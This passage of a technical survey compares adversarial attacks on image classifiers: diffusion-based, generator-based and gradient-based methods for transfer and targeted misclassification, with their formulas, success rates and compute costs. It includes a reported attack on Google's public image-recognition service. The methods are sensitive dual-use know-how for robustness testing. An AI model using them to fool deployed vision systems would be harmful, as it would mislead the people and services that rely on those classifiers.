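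Using very few steps makes the attack weaker. Roy and colleagues changed a classifier's gender prediction on 99.6% of celebrity portraits by acting at five steps, 77.8% at three and 37.8% at one, even though the single-step attack had a perturbation bound twice as large.

Early stopping saved time without this loss. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate against one classifier from 63.6% to 97.5% at a bound of 8/255. Roy and colleagues think that stopping early adds less fine-grained noise to the image.

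TAIGen works better as a transfer attack than as a white-box attack. With VGG-11 as the surrogate, TAIGen fooled ResNet-34 on 70.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 43.8% for projected gradient descent. With white-box access to ResNet-34, TAIGen succeeded on only 68.8%, while projected gradient descent succeeded on every image. TAIGen would therefore waste the seconds it spends on denoising in an ordinary white-box test.

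### Keeping memory constant

In IDATA, Pan and colleagues keep memory use from growing with the length of the denoising chain by making every step reversible. The attack updates each of its two copies of the latent, x and y, with the noise that the network predicts in the other:

u = a · x + b · n̂(y)

v = a · y + b · n̂(u)

Here n̂ is the predicted noise, and a and b are known numbers for that step. During the backward pass, the program can start from u and v and recover the earlier latents:

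y = (v − b · n̂(u)) / a

x = (u − b · n̂(y)) / a

Another operation mixes the two copies and is also reversible. The program therefore needs to store only the latest pair of latents and can recompute the rest as the gradient moves back through the chain.

Reversible steps reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB and hardly changed the average success rate (67.3% compared with 67.1%). The attack now fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and on a larger card a tester may be able to attack several images at once.

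IDATA saves memory but takes longer. It does about three times as much computation per denoising step as an ordinary chain, counting the passes for both copies and the recomputed results. Pan and colleagues do not report the time per image.

IDATA also restricts its changes to the coarse structure of the latent. This improved LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138 but lowered the success rate to 65.0%. The restriction adds little computation because it needs only a simple transform to separate the coarse structure from the fine detail.

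### Diffusion mathematics without a diffusion model

*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the equations of diffusion but removes the denoising network. The attack generates the noise that it mixes with the original image, so it does not need a network to predict that noise.

At each step, AdvAD estimates the final image by subtracting the current noise, then runs the target forward and backward on that estimate. It uses the gradient to adjust the noise so that the target becomes less confident in the true label. The final image is

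x′ = x + Σₜ λₜδₜ

where δₜ is the limited adjustment to the noise at step t, and

λₜ = √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ) − √((1 − aₜ₋₁)/aₜ₋₁)

Because a₀ = 1, the weights λₜ add up to √((1 − a_T)/a_T), where T is the number of steps. AdvAD limits each δₜ to the perturbation bound ε divided by this sum, so the total change to any pixel cannot exceed ε. The equation also shows that AdvAD is close to an ordinary gradient attack, since it adds up many gradient-based changes, which shrink as the target's confidence in the true label falls.

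Li and colleagues ran AdvAD for 1,000 steps at a bound of 8/255 and timed it on an RTX 3090. The table compares it with two other non-learned attacks, projected gradient descent and SSAH, and with three diffusion attacks. SSAH hides its changes in the fine detail of an image. DiffPGD, one of the diffusion attacks, combines projected gradient descent with denoising. All the attacks are white-box. The times evidently cover all 1,000 photographs.

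| Attack | ResNet-50, seconds | ConvNeXt-B, seconds | Success, ResNet-50 / ConvNeXt-B (%) | FID, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 25 | 127 | 98.6 / 99.9 | 35.25 |
| SSAH | 428 | 3,423 | 99.7 / 84.6 | 4.48 |
| AdvAD | 2,201 | 15,240 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 2.42 |
| DiffPGD | 6,057 | 6,325 | 92.1 / 76.9 | 22.18 |
| DiffAttack | 34,954 | 35,417 | 96.6 / 97.8 | 55.29 |
| ACA | 82,239 | 83,149 | 89.8 / 82.2 | 69.57 |

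On ResNet-50, AdvAD was 16 times as fast as DiffAttack and 37 times as fast as ACA, with a higher success rate than either. It also made much smaller changes. The largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged about 1% of the full range, compared with 74% for DiffAttack.

An attack without a diffusion model can be slower than one with a diffusion model. AdvAD doesn't use one, but it runs the classifier forward and backward 1,000 times per image. When the classifier changed from ResNet-50 to the heavier ConvNeXt-B, AdvAD's time rose sevenfold, to more than twice that of DiffPGD. The times of the attacks that use a diffusion model rose by less than 5%, because most of their computation goes into the diffusion model, whichever classifier they attack.

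Batching may account for part of the difference on ResNet-50. AdvAD took 2.2 milliseconds per gradient on that model, about the same as MI-FGSM took when Niu and colleagues ran it in batches of 64. If AdvAD also ran in batches while the diffusion attacks processed single images, removing the network saves less time than the table suggests.

The times for ACA also differ between the two studies. It took 82 seconds per image on the RTX 3090, 2.4 times as long as DiffAttack, but 115 seconds on the L40, a newer processor, where it took 6.3 times as long as DiffAttack. The studies must have used different settings or counted different parts of the work, perhaps the inversion.

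AdvAD's small changes do not transfer well. In tests by Pan and colleagues, images made on ResNet-50 with 1,000 steps fooled VGG-19 15.1% of the time, compared with an 11.3% error rate on unaltered photographs. Images made with ten steps fooled it 42.9% of the time, compared with 36.0% for projected gradient descent. The ten-step version uses a hundredth as many gradients as the 1,000-step version, but its changes are about as large as those of projected gradient descent.

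A further version, AdvAD-X, skips the gradient whenever the current estimate already fools the target, which cut the time on ResNet-50 from 2,201 to 806 seconds. But its changes are often smaller than half a step in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase them when the image is saved to an ordinary file. Li and colleagues fed the unrounded values directly to the classifier, which is possible in a white-box test but not for an attacker who uploads photographs.

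### What the additional time buys

The main arguments for using a diffusion model are that its images look natural without a pixel bound and transfer better. The evidence for better transfer is stronger, though it depends on the target model. Pan and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and measured how often each attack fooled other models.

| Attack | VGG-19 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ConvNeXt (%) | Swin-B (%) | Average of ten models (%) | LPIPS | FID |
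|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 75.9 | 76.0 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 48.7 | 0.136 | 97.9 |
| ACA | 67.7 | 69.4 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 0.378 | 76.6 |
| DiffAttack | 75.6 | 69.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 0.137 | 62.6 |
| IDATA | 78.8 | 71.3 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 0.133 | 59.8 |

PI-FGSM did as well as the diffusion attacks on VGG-19 and better on Inception-v3. On ConvNeXt and on Swin-B, a transformer, its success rate was less than half of DiffAttack's. Hours of denoising can therefore help a lot when a tester knows little about the target's architecture, but may add nothing when the surrogate resembles the target. The benefit also depends on the surrogate, since DiffAttack averaged 39.3% and PI-FGSM 38.7% when Inception-v3 was the surrogate.

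The difference was larger on four classifiers hardened against pixel changes. With an MLP-Mixer as the surrogate, PI-FGSM fooled them on 21.0% of images on average, DiffAttack on 47.5%, ACA on 61.0% and IDATA on 62.8%. These classifiers already misclassify about 17% of unaltered photographs, so PI-FGSM had little effect. The diffusion attacks also weakened less against defences that use another model, often a diffusion model, to clean images before classification.

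However, these comparisons leave out the strongest recent gradient attacks, such as gradient-guided sampling, which had an average success rate of 82.1% in tests by Niu and colleagues. Those tests used different models and included the surrogate itself, so this rate is not directly comparable with the rates in the table. But it is high enough that comparing DiffAttack or ACA only with PI-FGSM cannot show that transfer requires a diffusion model.

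The evidence on image quality is mixed. In the table above, PI-FGSM and DiffAttack have almost the same LPIPS, but PI-FGSM has a much worse FID. Li and colleagues found that projected gradient descent produced images closer to the originals than DiffAttack did by both measures, with an LPIPS of 0.052 compared with 0.113. They used a bound of 8/255 and measured success on the target model itself, where small changes are enough. The advantage of diffusion models in image quality therefore depends partly on how strongly the competing pixel attack changes the image.

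AdvAD is a better choice for a tester with white-box access who wants changes that people cannot see. It needs no additional network, it succeeded on nearly every image, and its images stayed much closer to the originals. It cannot replace a diffusion attack for testing larger changes to texture or content, because its pixel bound excludes them.

Larger changes may also make the original label wrong. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* shows one example in which ACA added a second aircraft to a photograph, and others in which it redrew the scene around a vehicle. Steering an image towards a wrong class can add features of that class, so the classifier's new prediction may be partly correct. Someone has to check for such cases before counting the classifier's errors, and the published times do not include this work.

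## Head-to-head experiments on forcing a chosen wrong label

The strongest argument for training an attack comes from targeted transfer, where an image made on a surrogate model must make a different model predict one chosen label. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, used projected gradient descent to push photographs towards ten chosen labels. With white-box access to ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 93.7% of images. When they tried the ResNet-50 images on DenseNet-121, only 1.4% received the chosen label.

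### Why targeted transfer seemed to need training

A targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier has to move an image into the region of one chosen label out of 1,000, whereas an untargeted attack only has to move it out of the true label's region. The boundary of the chosen label's region is rarely in the same place in two models.

In a 2017 contest, one team ran ten-step targeted attacks on single models and tested the 1,000 resulting images on other models. The images made the other models less accurate but almost never produced the chosen label, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

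#### Auxiliary classifiers for each label and layer

Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues tried to solve the problem with the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), published in 2020. FDA trains small auxiliary classifiers on the surrogate's internal layers. Each one learns from labelled images to recognise one label from the activations of one layer. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, describe the loss that the attack then minimises. In slightly different notation, it is

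J(cₗ(hₗ(x′)), t) − η · ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖ / ‖hₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ gives the activations of layer l, and cₗ is the auxiliary classifier for the chosen label t. J is small when cₗ detects t in the altered image x′. The second term, with weight η, rewards activations that differ from those of the original photograph.

A later version combines several layers. With four layers and all 1,000 ImageNet labels, it needs 4,000 auxiliary classifiers. FDA still runs a gradient search on every image, so faster attacks can never make up for the training time, and only a higher success rate could justify it.

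#### A generator for each label

Naseer and colleagues instead trained a generator for each label. They argue that searching for a perturbation on one image fits it to the class boundaries of one surrogate, which other models do not share. Their method, Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), uses real photographs of the chosen class to learn how a network represents that class.

In each training step, the generator alters a batch of ordinary photographs, and the frozen surrogate processes them alongside a batch of real photographs of the class. The main part of the loss is

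KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′)

P′ stands for the surrogate's outputs on the altered photographs and Q for its outputs on the real ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A second part of the loss does the same for rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the photographs. A third part compares how similar the images in each batch are to one another. None of this requires the surrogate to have learned class labels, so TTP also works with a network trained on unlabelled images.

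Each generator trained for 20 epochs on 50,000 ordinary photographs, with 1,300 photographs of the chosen class. Training also uses an altered copy of each ordinary photograph, so it takes 2 million gradients through the surrogate. A 300-step gradient attack uses the same number of gradients to attack about 6,700 images.

Naseer and colleagues tested the generators on 49,950 photographs per label, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a bound of 16/255. The table shows how often other models gave the chosen label, averaged over ten labels. DIM is a gradient attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and Po+Trip uses a loss designed for targeted attacks.

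| Attack | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| DIM | 15.5 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Po+Trip | 19.4 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Generator of Poursaeed and colleagues | 71.7 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| TTP | 81.6 | 78.2 | 80.6 |

On a smaller set of images, TTP reached 84.4% on DenseNet-121, while FDA reached 48.3%. These results were good evidence for training, but the gradient attacks ran at their default settings. Zhao, Liu and Larson point out that targeted attacks in such studies typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer.

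### More steps and a different loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson ran gradient attacks for up to 300 steps, combining momentum, gradient smoothing, and DIM's random resizing and padding. Of these three, only the resizing and padding greatly improved targeted transfer by itself, probably because it stops the attack from relying on details that matter to the surrogate at one image size. The researchers also replaced the usual loss.

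#### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

The last layer of a classifier gives each label j a score zⱼ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The usual loss for a targeted attack is the cross-entropy for the chosen label t:

L_CE = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zₜ is exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is pₜ. Therefore

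∂L_CE/∂zₜ = −1 + pₜ

This derivative is −0.5 when the surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 0.5, but only −0.01 when the probability is 0.99. The probability often gets this high long before the image can fool another model, and the gradient then almost disappears.

Zhao, Liu and Larson's logit attack leaves out the softmax and simply raises the chosen label's logit:

L_logit = −zₜ, so ∂L_logit/∂zₜ = −1

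The derivative is now constant, however confident the surrogate becomes.

This may not be the whole explanation, because a sign step ignores the overall size of the gradient. The momentum rule that Zhao, Liu and Larson give also rescales each new gradient before adding it to the earlier ones. The full cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

∇L_CE = −(1 − pₜ) · (∇zₜ − Σ qⱼ∇zⱼ)

where the sum covers the other labels and qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₜ). Rescaling cancels the fading factor 1 − pₜ but leaves a difference in direction. Cross-entropy raises the chosen logit relative to its strongest rivals, whereas the logit loss raises the chosen logit alone.

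*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) measured the chosen label's logit and its lead over other labels during the search, and found that with cross-entropy both rise mostly in the first few steps. Both keep rising with the logit loss, although the logits of many other labels rise too.

#### The effect of 20, 100 and 300 steps

The table gives Zhao, Liu and Larson's success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a bound of 16/255. Each of the 1,000 photographs had its own specified wrong label. Each cell lists the rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

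| Model attacked | Cross-entropy (%) | Logit loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |

On DenseNet-121, the two losses were almost equal after 20 steps, but the logit loss was 30 percentage points ahead after 300. Running more steps can even reverse a ranking. With several surrogates similar to the target, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but fell behind after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%).

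The logit attack took about three seconds per image on a P100 in batches of 20, or roughly 50 minutes for the whole set. That is 10 milliseconds per step, a tenth of the time the same researchers measured for a gradient attack on single images in their colour experiments, also on a P100.

More steps did not compensate for a poor surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the logit attack reached only 13.2% on DenseNet-121. TTP reached 45.8% on the same model with VGG-19 as its surrogate. The images and labels were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training helps more when the surrogate's gradients transfer badly.

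### The direct comparison with TTP

Zhao, Liu and Larson then compared the logit attack with TTP on the same images and the same ten labels. Both attacks used either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different sizes.

| Bound | Surrogates | Attack | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | One | TTP | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| 16/255 | One | Logit | 75.9 | 72.5 |
| 16/255 | Four | TTP | 92.9 | 89.6 |
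| 16/255 | Four | Logit | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| 8/255 | One | TTP | 37.5 | 46.7 |
| 8/255 | One | Logit | 44.5 | 46.8 |
| 8/255 | Four | TTP | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| 8/255 | Four | Logit | 92.6 | 87.0 |

With one surrogate, TTP kept a small lead at the larger bound, but at the smaller bound the logit attack was seven points ahead on DenseNet-121 and level with TTP on VGG-16. With four surrogates, the logit attack did better in every comparison, by more than 20 points at the smaller bound. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that TTP relies on drawing visible features of the chosen class into the image, which is harder when pixels can change less.

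The comparison matched the surrogates, images, labels and bounds, but not the computation or data. For ten labels and 1,000 images, the logit attack with one surrogate needs 3 million gradients. Training ten TTP generators takes 20 million, and each was also trained on over 50,000 photographs. Training would probably save time if a tester attacked all 49,950 photographs in Naseer and colleagues' test, because the logit attack would need 15 million gradients for each label, compared with 2 million to train that label's generator.

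Two models are also too few to establish which attack transfers better. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares TTP with a refined logit attack and includes a third model. At a bound of 16/255, the two attacks were about equal on DenseNet-121 (79.5% for TTP and 78.8% for the logit attack), but on the third model TTP succeeded on 39.8% of images and the logit attack on 23.2%. So in 2024 a generator could still have a substantial advantage on a model to which attacks transferred poorly.

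The evidence against FDA is less direct. Its code was not available, so Zhao, Liu and Larson compared the attacks only on images that started as random noise and could change without limit. With the same number of steps, FDA reached 65.8% on DenseNet-121, against 69.3% for cross-entropy and 84.1% for the logit loss. This setting removes the influence of the original photograph, but testers would not normally use these attacks this way.

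### The cost of a stronger generator

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, made generators stronger by training them against surrogates that keep changing. Their method, M3D, rests on an upper limit for how often an attack fails on an unknown model:

failure on the target ≤ failure on the surrogate + largest disagreement between two good classifiers + a small term

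Most attacks reduce only the failure on the surrogate, but M3D is designed to reduce the disagreement as well. It starts with two pretrained surrogates and alternates between training the generator and training the surrogates. The generator learns to make both surrogates give the chosen label and agree with each other. The surrogates then learn to disagree about the altered images while still classifying ordinary photographs correctly, which requires labelled data.

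This makes training take much more computation. M3D has two surrogates, runs them on both altered and ordinary images, and computes gradients for their parameters. Training therefore takes roughly 3G + 14M per image, compared with 3G + 2M for a generator trained against one frozen surrogate, where G and M are again forward passes through the generator and a surrogate.

#### Ten hours against 40 minutes

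In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained an M3D generator on an RTX 4090 to force the label "street sign". Training took ten hours and 50,000 images to reach a success rate of 60%. A gradient attack that randomly rescaled the image at every step reached about the same rate in 40 minutes, with no training data.

*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports what appears to be the same experiment with 1,000 images, so the rescaling attack took 2.4 seconds per image. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the generator becomes faster overall after about 15,000 images for this one label, ignoring the very short time it needs per image.

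Other timings in the two papers are higher. S4ST, the full attack that Liu, Peng and colleagues built around rescaling, also outperformed M3D on this label, succeeding on over 80% of images.

| Attack and source of its timing | Seconds per image | Break-even point for M3D, images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, 40-minute experiment | 2.4 | 15,000 |
| S4ST, Liu and colleagues | 1.45 | 25,000 |
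| S4ST, Peng and colleagues | 0.41 | 88,000 |
| Rescaling, Peng and colleagues | 0.31 | 116,000 |

Part of the spread may come from image size, because enlarging an image slows every pass through the surrogate. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the extra time in the 40-minute run to this. S4ST avoids the problem by cropping a piece of the image before enlarging it. But even the attack without any rescaling took 0.28 seconds in the earlier paper and 1.24 seconds in the later one on the same type of processor, possibly because the later timings used batches of only ten. In any case, a tester would have to attack at least 15,000 images with one label before M3D saved time.

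Before using S4ST, Liu and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings on 50 images, which took two and a quarter hours. They did this once for all labels, and the same settings worked for several other image tasks. M3D, by contrast, needs ten hours for each new label.

#### Why rescaling can replace training data

In Liu and colleagues' tests, a gradient attack with momentum and smoothing but no random transformation succeeded on 0.8% of images, averaged over 14 models. Adding random rescaling raised this to 58.0%, more than rotation, shearing or any other single transformation they tried. The full S4ST attack also rescales parts of the image separately and sometimes flips it or changes its colours. It reached 83.0% after 900 steps.

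Peng and colleagues suggest that the transformations play a similar role to a generator's training images. A classifier responds to different objects and textures in a photograph at different sizes. A change that produces the chosen label at all these sizes has to work against many kinds of content, much as a generator's changes have to work on many photographs. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) applies a related idea, using the whole image and a crop from it at each step, which takes two forward passes.

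Rescaling may also work because researchers commonly train classifiers on randomly cropped and resized photographs, so different models learn to tolerate the same changes in size. When Liu and colleagues used surrogates trained with less of this variation, their attacks transferred less well. The success of S4ST may therefore depend on this shared training practice. For face recognition, where images usually have a fixed scale, they had to simplify the attack.

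#### Results on ten labels

Liu and colleagues also compared S4ST with trained attacks on the ten labels from the TTP tests, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate for all attacks. DRA and SASD-WS retrain the surrogate and then run a gradient search on each image. C-GSP is a generator that can target several labels. The table shows results on Inception-v3, the transformer Swin and a ResNet-50 lightly hardened against pixel changes, followed by the average over 15 models.

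| Attack | Training images | Inception-v3 (%) | Swin (%) | Hardened ResNet-50 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 1.2 million | 20.5 | 26.5 | 1.8 | 30.9 |
| TTP | 50,000 | 38.4 | 35.6 | 5.4 | 39.1 |
| M3D | 50,000 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 9.2 | 63.8 |
| DRA | 1.2 million | 69.2 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 68.2 |
| SASD-WS | 1.2 million | 85.2 | 70.4 | 20.8 | 71.6 |
| S4ST | None | 86.2 | 88.0 | 28.3 | 77.7 |

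S4ST more than doubled TTP's success rate on Inception-v3, so a targeted attack on that model no longer requires training. Its advantage over the generators is probably a little smaller than it looks, because its changes to the images were about a fifth larger overall than TTP's or M3D's. All the attacks had the same pixel bound, but the generators used less of it. Peng and colleagues also designed S4ST and ran the comparison themselves, though they report using the TTP and M3D generators that the original researchers had released.

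Peng and colleagues tried to make Google's public image-recognition service return one of five chosen labels. S4ST succeeded on 57% of images and M3D on 35%.

DRA had by far the best result on the hardened model. It retrains the surrogate once, and the new surrogate works for any label. This result supports training more strongly than any of the generators' results in the comparison, but DRA does not save time per image because the attacker still has to run the gradient search.

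### One generator for many labels

A generator can avoid separate training runs if it receives the chosen label as an input, as the CIFAR-10 generator of Phan and colleagues does. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, developed C-GSP to do this for transfer between ImageNet classifiers. A small network turns the label into a list of numbers, and the generator combines these with its internal description of the image. Each training step pairs random photographs with random labels and minimises

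CE(f(x + g(x, c)), c)

where f is the surrogate, g the generator, c the label and CE the cross-entropy. The generator's last operation, ε · tanh, keeps every pixel change within the bound.

In a test with several target labels, a single C-GSP generator shared across the labels outperformed an earlier method that trained a separate generator for each one. C-GSP succeeded on 51.1% of images, averaged over six ordinary models, which was six points more than the earlier method. Against three hardened models, it succeeded on 36.4% of images, a lead of 31 points.

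Covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels was harder. A single generator lacked the capacity, so Yang and colleagues divided the labels among 10 to 20 generators. They grouped dissimilar labels together because a generator had more trouble learning similar ones. The average success rate was 29.1%, still higher than that of the gradient attacks they tested, including the logit attack. C-GSP was also more than ten times as fast once trained.

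C-GSP can need far less training than a separate generator for each label. If its 20 generators each train on 1.2 million images, one epoch takes 24 million gradients through the surrogate. A 300-step gradient attack uses the same number on 80,000 images, or 80 per label. Ten epochs would raise this break-even point to 800 images per label, compared with 6,700 for TTP. By this count, a tester with a few thousand images for every label might save time over the gradient attack with C-GSP, but not with a separate generator for each label.

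This answers the objection about the number of training runs, but only for one surrogate. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes that TTP needs a generator for every combination of surrogate and label, so the break-even point for a whole test rises with the number of each. C-GSP removes most of the increase from adding labels but does not reduce the increase from adding surrogates.

The larger problem is C-GSP's low success rate, which averaged 30.9% in Liu and colleagues' comparison, less than half of S4ST's and below those of TTP and M3D. C-GSP made smaller changes than any other attack in the table, which may account for part of the difference. A tester who accepts a lower success rate could also run a gradient attack for fewer steps, so C-GSP's speed advantage over a 900-step attack is not a fair measure of the time saved by sharing a generator.

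### What a test with ten labels hides

The usual ten target labels are grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. Naseer and colleagues took them from the FDA experiments, which started only from photographs of the other nine classes, and extended the test to photographs of all 999 other classes. Later studies of generators adopted this extended version.

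With only ten labels, training a separate generator for each is practical, and each generator attacks many images with the same label, which is the best case for spreading out training time. Even so, at ten hours per label, M3D needs 100 hours of training, while S4ST can attack 1,000 images with each label in about four hours. The published tables of ten-label results omit training and attack times.

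The original set of 1,000 photographs, which specifies a target label for each image, is much less favourable to M3D. Liu and colleagues estimate that M3D would need about 10,000 hours on one RTX 4090, or almost 14 months, to cover 1,000 labels. Most of the generators would attack only one or two images. S4ST can process the whole set in 24 minutes.

A test with ten labels also shows little of C-GSP's main advantage, which is that it can cover hundreds of labels without hundreds of training runs. The ten labels may also be easier than average. When Naseer and colleagues trained TTP for 100 labels drawn from across ImageNet, its success rate fell from 81.6% to 77.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 78.2% to 69.6% on VGG-19.

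The difficulty of forcing a given label also varies from one photograph to the next. Zhao, Liu and Larson ranked all 1,000 labels by the probability the model assigned them for the original image. The logit attack succeeded on 83.8% of images when the chosen label was the second most likely, but on 52.8% when it was the least likely. The success rate with cross-entropy loss fell from 89.9% to 25.1%, so testing only likely labels would have made cross-entropy look like the better loss.

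## Experiments on how much training data is needed, and from where

Awad and colleagues trained each Tricker on 4,000 images, M3D used 50,000, and Stable Diffusion was trained on a far larger collection. These totals do not show how many images an attack needs, whether the images must resemble the target's training data, or whether they need labels. A transfer attack also depends on the images used to train its surrogate. Experiments that vary the data source suggest that the surrogate's training images often matter more than the generator's.

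### Generators trained on paintings, comics and X-rays

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues tested whether a generator can learn from images unlike the ones it will later alter. They trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays, then used them on ImageNet photographs. Later papers call the method CDA, for cross-domain attack.

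CDA trains its generator to raise the loss

CE(f(x′) − f(x), y)

where f gives the surrogate's scores for the altered image x′ and the original x, CE is the cross-entropy, and y is the label that the surrogate gives the original. Because y comes from the surrogate, nobody has to label the training images. Subtracting f(x) makes the generator lower the label's score relative to where it started. With paintings as training data and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, this loss fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.2% of photographs, compared with 66.5% for ordinary cross-entropy.

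The table gives fooling rates (the share of photographs whose predicted label changes) at a bound of 10/255. The generators for paintings, comics and X-rays trained for ten epochs. One surrogate was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and the other was ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays.

| Generator's training images | Number | ImageNet surrogate, tested on VGG-19 (%) | X-ray surrogate, tested on VGG-19 (%) | X-ray surrogate, tested on ResNet-50 (%) |
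|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 93.3 | – | – |
| Comics | 50,000 | 88.8 | 48.5 | 33.7 |
| Paintings | 80,000 | 85.9 | 47.1 | 31.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | – | 40.8 | 22.0 |
| None (random noise) | 0 | – | 23.6 | 18.1 |

Training the generator on 50,000 comics instead of 1.2 million photographs lowered the success rate on VGG-19 by less than five percentage points. Replacing the ImageNet surrogate with the X-ray one lowered success by about 40 points, although the two surrogates also had different architectures. When both the surrogate and the generator were trained only on X-rays, the attack on ResNet-50 was just four points better than random noise. The paper's best-known success rates, about 99%, all come from generators trained against ImageNet classifiers.

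Training on comics or paintings sometimes worked better than training on ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the generator trained on comics fooled ResNet-152 on 58.2% of images, compared with 52.6% for the one trained on ImageNet. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a bound of 16/255, paintings gave the best results on three hardened classifiers, with an average success rate of 70%, compared with 51% for ImageNet and 36% for comics.

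These differences may partly reflect the length of training. Naseer and colleagues found that training a generator for more epochs made its attacks more effective against ordinary classifiers but less effective against hardened ones, so they stopped training early for the hardened ones.

### From ImageNet to birds, cars and house numbers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced BIA in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. The method trains a generator on ImageNet and uses it to attack classifiers for other tasks. The attacker has no images or labels from those tasks and makes no queries to the classifiers.

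BIA ignores the surrogate's predicted label, because the target may not have that label at all. It minimises

cos(h(x′), h(x))

where h gives the activations of one of the surrogate's middle layers and cos is the cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Middle layers respond to textures and simple shapes, which are useful for many tasks. In one version, BIA also shifts and rescales the colours of the training images at random to imitate other datasets.

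The next table gives average accuracy after attacks that used DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, with perturbations bounded by 10/255. The small-image datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The specialist classifiers distinguish bird species, car models and aircraft types. Projected gradient descent, DIM and SSP are non-learned attacks that each ran for 100 steps. SSP, like BIA, disturbs the surrogate's internal activations.

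| Attack | ImageNet classifiers (%) | Small-image classifiers (%) | Specialist classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 34.6 | 76.8 | 84.1 |
| DIM | 11.4 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| SSP | 14.2 | 70.9 | 48.7 |
| CDA | 12.4 | 65.1 | 61.9 |
| BIA | 12.1 | 66.7 | 29.2 |
| BIA with random colours | 7.4 | 62.9 | 27.7 |

On ImageNet, plain BIA was no better than DIM, which needs no training. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DIM lowered accuracy to 18.6%, compared with 24.9% for BIA and 32.0% for CDA. But on the specialist classifiers, BIA lowered accuracy by 39 points more than DIM did. Training was therefore most useful where the target's task differed from the surrogate's.

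Part of this advantage comes from the choice of loss. SSP reached 48.7% on the specialist classifiers without any training, so disturbing internal activations can help a non-learned attack too. The remaining gap of almost 20 points is a better estimate of the generator's contribution, although the two attacks differ in other ways.

BIA lost much more strength between tasks when the images were small. It removed more than four-fifths of the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy, but only about a fifth of the small-image classifiers'. On house numbers, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 86.1%. Zhang, Li and colleagues point to the low resolution of such images and to differences in how the classifiers scale their inputs. If the specialist classifiers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, as is common, they were also more similar to the surrogate than one would expect from their subjects.

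BIA trains for one epoch on about 1.2 million images, which takes roughly as many gradients as a 100-step attack on 12,000 images. The test sets for all eight datasets contain 121,146 images, and one generator can attack them all, so training and reusing it can take less computation than running the 100-step attack on every image. The saving matters little on datasets such as SVHN, where BIA barely works.

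### When the attacker does not know the target's data or labels

Most transfer experiments use a surrogate and a target trained on the same dataset with the same labels. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives the attacker information a real one would lack. Nearly all of the 18 earlier attacks it lists were tested with overlapping data and labels.

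To remove the overlap, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from Flickr, Google and similar services. They chose 25 classes, removed irrelevant images by hand, and trained surrogates on about 1,000 images per class. The surrogates distinguished two, 14 or about 25 classes. They then trained versions of Poursaeed and colleagues' generator to produce universal perturbations, and tested the perturbations on ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2 classifiers trained on ImageNet.

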